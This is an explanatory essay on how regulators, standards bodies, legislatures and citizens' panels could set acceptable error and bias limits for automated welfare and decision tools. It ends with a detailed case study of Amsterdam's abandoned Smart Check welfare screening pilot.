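A committee that writes a standard on bias has to say which measure of fairness providers should use. A realistic tool can't satisfy every measure when base rates differ between groups, so the committee's choice favours some people over others.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would probably happen in standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the European committees but don't vote on the standards. The public has also had to buy many standards to read them. In 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a toy safety case that there is an overriding public interest in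 access to standards that form part of EU law.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that members of parliament can't write a test procedure, and that a vague duty with no standard leaves each provider to invent its own. Public authorities also keep some control. The Commission can refuse to recognise a standard, and can write its own specifications if a standard doesn't deal adequately with fundamental rights. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard.

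These controls work only if someone notices the value judgement among the technical details. A committee can also avoid making that judgement. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't say what level is acceptable. An AI standard on the same model would leave the decision to the provider, who already has to make it under the Act.

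Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that standards specify the tests a provider must run and the results it must publish, so that people with a better claim to make the ethical choice can make it locally. For the benefits tool, the standard would define what counts as a wrong flag and require error rates for each group, and an elected council or minister would then decide whether 15% for younger applicants was too high. This is a good division of work provided the office must get that decision before it uses the tool, because otherwise it could publish the 15% figure and continue regardless.

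### American federal agencies

The American federal government leaves the judgement about acceptable limits to each agency. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued a memo on "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety.

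Agencies have to test such a system and assess its impact before they use it. Once it is in use, they have to monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical work, but has to report the waiver to OMB.

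The impact assessment includes a formal acceptance of the risk, so a named official can't easily claim that nobody made the decision. OMB doesn't say how much risk the official may accept, so two agencies could follow the memo with equal care while one allows a wrong-flag rate of 2% and the other allows 20%.

The memo doesn't bind the states, which administer large benefit programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance. In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024.

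### New laws in Colorado, California and Illinois

Three states passed laws in 2026 that deal with automated decisions or with the people who audit AI.

| | Applies to | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers | Disclosure, documentation and consumer rights | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state to recognise them as verifiers | Show expertise and independence | State must set criteria by January 2028 |
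| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check AI controls needed to comply with state law | Register with the state and stay independent | January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year | January 2028 |

Colorado's new law, which replaces a stricter one, is the closest to the benefits office's problem. The earlier act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops this duty. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, described the earlier law to CBS News (2026) as "pretty aggressive".

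A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI may delay the new duties beyond January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's Attorney General must also write disclosure rules by then, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

People will be able to ask for their personal data and have factual errors corrected, according to Digital Policy Alert. That helps someone whose payslip the software misread, but not someone it flagged on accurate data because the cut-off was too low. Companies can also still be held liable if they discriminate. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the law voids contract clauses that make one party cover another's liability for that other party's own discriminatory use of such tools, so a supplier can't pass that liability to its customer.

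Much will depend on which outcomes count as adverse. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* starts its definition of an "adverse outcome" with decisions that deny, end or materially reduce someone's access to something. Stopping a benefit resembles these, but opening an investigation while payments continue may not. The law firms' accounts describe duties to inform and document, but no maximum error rate.

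California chose to regulate the people who audit AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law lets a state agency recognise an AI auditor as an "independent verification organization". Applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use, and the agency sets and regularly revises the criteria for recognising them. No company has to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

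CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier draft of the law under which the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers if their plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". In an injury lawsuit, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft would have had a new state commission designate the certifiers. The enacted law contains no commission, no presumption of reasonable care and no test of acceptable risk.

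One argument for letting verifiers propose benchmarks is that testing methods change faster than statutes, and competition may produce better methods. But suppliers could then choose a verifier by its benchmark. The invented tool passes or fails depending on which error a rule limits, so its supplier would hire a verifier whose rule it passes. California forbids fees that depend on the result, but the supplier could predict the result from the verifier's published method before hiring it.

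The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult consumer and labour groups, but the law doesn't guarantee a seat for them or for the people AI systems make decisions about.

The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered auditors from January 2029. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the company they audit, check their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Auditors must list anything within the audit's scope that they couldn't assess, which should make a superficial audit easier to spot. But they give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

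Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, although only for a few companies. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

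Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. A developer that sets lax thresholds and follows them could therefore be reported as compliant. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident, so a million wrongly refused benefit claims would fall outside the Act. These figures set how severe a harm must be to count, but they don't limit how probable it may be.

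The enacted laws in California and Illinois regulate who checks, how independent the checker is and what the company writes down, but none requires anyone to state an acceptable level of risk. The laws could still help a legislature that later chose a limit, because it would already have auditors to enforce it.

### Australia's planned framework

In July 2026 Australia's government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews lists the framework among five AI safety priorities. It is meant to recognise the importance of fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but iTnews mentions no error limit, enforcement body or start date.

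The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness. Without such a body, agencies would have to check themselves, and their record on voluntary openness is poor.

The government could give the job to the Ombudsman, who already handles complaints about these systems. He would need statistical staff and the power to draw samples from an agency's files, because complaints alone don't reveal an error rate. He would also need the power to suspend a tool, or someone else would have to act on what he found.

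### Licensing before use

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the country. The new agency would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, set performance standards and require disclosure. The most complex and dangerous algorithms would need its approval before anyone could use them. Tutt compares algorithms with drugs because the makers of either may be unable to explain how their product works or predict what it will do.

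Licensing changes who is worse off while a tool's quality is uncertain. A faulty welfare tool can run under the EU's arrangement until an authority finds the fault, whereas licensing makes claimants wait for a possibly better tool while its supplier gathers evidence.

The FDA gained its powers after disasters. More than 100 Americans died in 1937 from a medicine made with a toxic solvent, and Congress required evidence of safety the following year. Congress didn't require proof that a medicine worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

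Drug trials also have an endpoint, an outcome that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a patient is alive after five years. Doctors can agree on whether a patient survived even if they disagree about the drug. Benefits tools lack an agreed endpoint because officials may disagree about which applications needed investigation. A licensing agency would therefore have to choose an endpoint before it could judge any evidence.

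The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because some drug endpoints are disputed. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had not been convinced that the drug helped patients. The FDA also accepts different rates of side effects for different drugs, and tolerates far more harm from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill.

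A licensing agency could work the same way, taking one kind of decision at a time. For welfare tools, the endpoint could be the share of sound applications that end in an investigation, which would also capture mistakes that caseworkers fail to correct. The agency could choose this endpoint without defining what counts as an error in hiring.

The FDA also clears many medical devices without a benchmark, because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A regulator could likewise compare a new benefits tool with an existing one, but small increases in error can add up. If each new tool is allowed to wrongly flag one percentage point more of honest applicants than the last, the rate can rise from 10% to 15% after five licensed replacements. A fixed ceiling on the rate would prevent this.

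A licence for software would also have to cover a particular use, because a tool that is acceptable in an office where a flag leads to a letter could be unacceptable where a flag stops payments. The office would need a new licence after any major change, which might discourage it from fixing faults. The FDA now lets makers of AI medical devices get certain changes approved in advance, and a licensing agency could do the same for routine updates.

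Licensing every tool would be slow and expensive, and the regulator might come to rely on the expertise of the companies it licenses. The case for licensing is strongest where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, home or income and is hard to reverse. Canada already requires Treasury Board approval for tools at its highest impact level. A tool that chooses who gets a reminder could be used without a licence, provided its operator regularly published results.

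### Citizens' panels and affected groups

An agency could let its own experts choose an acceptable error rate, or it could ask the public. One way to ask the public is a citizens' jury, a small group of people, selected to reflect the population, who hear evidence for several days before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two juries held in Britain in 2019.

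Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors considered four kinds of decision: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For each one, they chose between three AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less explanation it gave. In the two medical cases, the jurors favoured accuracy. In the other two, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more, partly because it could help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias.

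A survey about trust in AI in general would not have shown this difference between decisions. But 36 people are too few to represent the country precisely, and the organisers chose both the options and the witnesses. Rudin argues that real systems may not involve such a neat trade-off. The jurors also didn't set a maximum error rate.

The benefits office could ask a panel to set the limit. Members would learn what happens after someone is flagged, hear from investigators and from people the office had wrongly investigated, and then compare the results of several cut-offs for flagging. They would vote on how many honest people the office may investigate for each extra case of fraud it finds. Publishing the votes as well as the final figure would show how much the members disagreed.

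Choosing members purely at random could leave out the people most affected. If 5% of adults claim the benefit, a random panel of 36 has a 16% chance of including no claimants (0.95³⁶). The office could reserve half the seats for claimants. That would overrepresent them, but they bear nearly all the harm from wrong flags.

The usual objection to consultation is that it changes little when the people consulted have no power. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, made this objection in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks forms of participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with the pilot of its screening model even though the city's council of welfare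 recipients opposed the model.

Participants can have a more direct effect. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh food charity to decide which organisations should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the models voted on where each donation should go. The researchers report that this made both the process and the distribution fairer. The project was small and its participants broadly shared a goal, so it doesn't show that claimants and fraud investigators could agree as easily.

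If claimants had a veto, a panel could choose a limit so low that the office found almost no errors, and taxpayers would have no say. A legislature could instead set a range, for example a ceiling on wrongful investigations between 5% and 12%, and let the panel make a binding choice within it. If the minister wanted a different figure, she would have to ask the legislature to change the range in public.

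### How limits can become benchmarks

The first limit that a panel or minister chooses will partly be a guess. It can become a benchmark as offices apply it, publish what happened and revise it.

A regulator can start from comparable results. Suppose 40 benefits offices publish the share of sound applications they wrongly investigate, using the same definition and sampling method. Half have rates of 10% or less, and a quarter have rates of 7% or less. After checking that the better offices don't simply have easier cases or miss more errors, the regulator could set a ceiling of 10% and announce that it will fall to 7% in three years. The results would show that 7% is achievable, but not that it is acceptable, because even the best offices might be careless.

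Incident reports can reveal harms that don't show up in averages. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a tool unlawfully singled out non-citizens, that could therefore count as a serious incident even if nobody was injured. From 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents and any recommended changes to the law. The individual incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, so outside researchers will have little chance to check the agency's summaries.

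Regulators can't tell how often a tool goes wrong from a count of reported incidents alone. An office that reports 40 incidents may have a worse tool than one that reports five, or it may be larger or report more honestly. Regulators can use the reports to decide what to measure, then measure it with random samples.

Courts and tribunals gradually settle definitions. Suppose a tribunal rules that an application counts as sound if the office caused the mistake in it. In the invented office, this might reclassify 150 applications as sound, 100 of which the tool had flagged. Wrong flags would rise from 900 to 1,000, and sound applications from 9,000 to 9,150, so the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 10.9%. The rate would now exceed a 10% limit although the tool had not changed. Offices would have to recalculate their earlier figures before anyone could compare one year with the next.

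Limits also need review dates. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, makes its tests harder every few years. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, because the tests had become harder and the car had barely changed. The four-fifths rule had no review schedule, and American employers were still using its 1972 figure half a century later.

A regulator could avoid this by publishing the reasons for its first ceiling and reviewing it every three years against the latest results. The old ceiling should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so an office can't escape the limit by delaying the review.

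## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot

Amsterdam tried to do much of this for a real benefits office. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials tested it for bias, measured the bias of their own caseworkers, consulted welfare recipients and ran a limited live trial before abandoning the tool.

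Galdón-Clavell points out that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems in public use. Smart Check is an exception because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse wrote tests and the city ran them and returned the totals, which Lighthouse had to trust. The city couldn't reproduce all its own earlier figures exactly, although the new results pointed the same way.

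### What Smart Check had to decide

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every new application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. An investigation may delay payments. An official estimated that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by reporters from Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

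The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and treat groups more equally. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

People would still make the final decision. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says that after a flag, one employee checks whether the application is worth investigating, another investigates it, and a third decides on the benefit. The first employee could dismiss a wrong flag before a full investigation began.

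The tool used 15 data points, which the register groups under home address, housing situation, previous benefits, assets and income. One was the number of addresses the city had on file for the applicant. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that people can read. It adds up a contribution from each data point and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.3, her past addresses add 0.4, her savings add 0.2 and the other contributions cancel out. Her total of 0.3 converts to a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 0.57, which is just above the pilot's actual cut-off of 0.56, so she is flagged. Without the contribution from her addresses, she would have scored 0.48 and would not have been flagged.

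Even a readable model doesn't show which groups will get most of the wrong flags, because an input such as the number of past addresses may vary with nationality.

### The first bias tests

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn the investigators' prejudices. Officials also admitted that deciding which of these cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

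To test for bias, the city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. This is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
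| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last favours them, an example of the conflict between fairness measures.

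A weakness of the city's measure is that it divides the number of wrongly flagged applications by all applications, including those that did need investigation. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones needed investigation. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14%, the tool would still have wrongly flagged about 26% of sound Dutch applications and 35% of sound non-Dutch ones.

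The city also tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

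The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Few organisations find out how their own staff are biased before they introduce a tool. Knowing this let the city compare the tool with its caseworkers on fairness as well as accuracy.

### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had needed investigation. If each of those 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, both groups carry the weight of 50 cases. The city adjusted the weights this way for non-Western applicants and in the opposite direction for Western applicants.

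This worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city didn't try to correct other differences, and men remained more likely than women to get a wrong flag. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse found that this gap had widened, which the city hadn't checked for.

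Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the averages could still leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off. But in internal tests the system was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The register lists the pilot as running from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

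The sources also disagree about what the caseworkers did. The Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the tool. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the tool had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. The register may explain the difference, because it describes an employee checking the tool's result afterwards. This isn't an independent comparison, since the employee already knows what the tool recommended.

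Lighthouse published the counts from its analysis as a dataset, but its written account doesn't give the percentage of applications flagged or of flags confirmed. It reports that investigations increased and were about as likely as before to find a problem, which would mean the city investigated more people who had done nothing wrong.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports nearly the opposite. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. If investigations rose and the share confirmed stayed the same, false positives can't have fallen, so either the two accounts use different comparisons or one is wrong. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it uses totals the city supplied and explains its measures. Neither account is based on a side-by-side test, though, so the claim that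 the tool was no better than caseworkers is less certain than it sounds.

The cut-off probably caused much of the increase in investigations. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the true shares were 50% and 7%, and the two sets of cases were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07 ÷ 0.93, because such cases are rarer in ordinary use, gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. An official who thought that the people flagged probably needed investigation would have been badly mistaken. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

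The changes in bias are harder to explain.

| Who got wrong flags more often | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| By parenthood | Not checked | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

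In the pilot, the tool was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers it had replaced. Reweighting may have gone too far for the people who applied in 2023, or the result may be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the tool wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 15% of the time. If the tool wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would do so less than 4% of the time. The result for gender therefore suggests bias but doesn't prove it, and a pilot of this size could show very little about women with a migration background or any other small group.

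### The council of welfare recipients

In late 2021, long before the pilot, city officials presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected strongly, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

The council objected that variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the tool, and that residents had no democratic control over how the city used algorithms on their data. It also considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure understates what the tool might have found, because it was also meant to flag honest mistakes. But the figure does support the council's privacy objection, since the city would have processed every applicant's data to find a small minority.

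The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Emotion is a weak reason to discount the council's advice, especially since non-claimants in the American and British surveys misjudged what claimants wanted.

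Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. Officials informed its members in March 2023, the planned launch month, and didn't ask them to vote.

### Limits the city had and hadn't set

The city decided more before the pilot than most operators do in advance. It had chosen its measure of fairness, its cut-off and the direction in which it wanted each result to move, and the team knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias.

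Neither the register nor the later accounts give a figure for the largest acceptable difference between groups, how much the tool had to improve on caseworkers, or the number of applications needed to judge either. The evaluation couldn't determine whether the tool discriminated, and they don't describe what the city would do if the results were unclear.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No trial could have provided that certainty. Before the pilot, the city had defended the tool in the register by claiming only that it treated most groups more equally than the existing process did. The city then replaced the old screening, so it could no longer compare the two to test that claim.

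De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. Assuming the same invented rates for men and women, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to roughly that number. The city could have collected the additional applications without acting on the flags, as it had in its earlier test. Agreeing on a sample size in advance would have shown the city that 1,600 applications were probably too few to detect such a difference, and might have made a longer trial politically easier to defend.

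### What people concluded from it

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, told the reporters that the city would never again use AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." He thought starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been a mistake. The city hasn't rejected algorithms in general. In a letter written weeks before the pilot ended, the city government said that giving them up completely was neither possible nor desirable, and gave the example of cars that scan for unpaid parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Payment records show whether a driver has paid, so that task has a ground truth that Smart Check's lacked.

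De Zwart had recommended stopping because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and the city hadn't shown that the tool was useful enough to justify that risk. He also objected to using past behaviour to predict what people will do, although Smart Check looked for problems in applications people had already made. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

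Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision to stop the pilot because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

The city did plan to look into it. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council from around mid-2024, Groot Wassink acknowledged that bias can't be ruled out because everyone has biases. He said that a second person checks each decision, and announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. No published result of the trial was found, and by June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

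### Did the safeguards work?

There is a good case that they did. The city tested its first model without harming anyone, found a serious bias and corrected it on the test data. It limited the pilot to nearly 1,600 applications and stopped within months after seeing poor results. By contrast, the DWP used its housing benefit algorithm for three years while two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and another €35,000 on Deloitte, which is little compared with the cost of a national scandal. On this reading, failure is an ordinary result of a trial, and the city was right to hold one.

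The other reading is that the city spent years refining a tool it shouldn't have built. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. The pilot went wrong despite the bias tests and expert approvals, and the welfare recipients had advised against it more than a year earlier.

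The pilot's failure doesn't show that its aim was impossible. A better cut-off might have reduced the number of investigations, and a larger trial might have shown a smaller difference between groups. But recipients objected to the use of their data as well as to errors, so even a successful pilot would not have resolved all their objections. The safeguards let Amsterdam test the tool and stop it. They didn't settle whether the city should screen welfare applicants this way, because the elected councillors who could have decided that heard about the project only when it was ready to launch.
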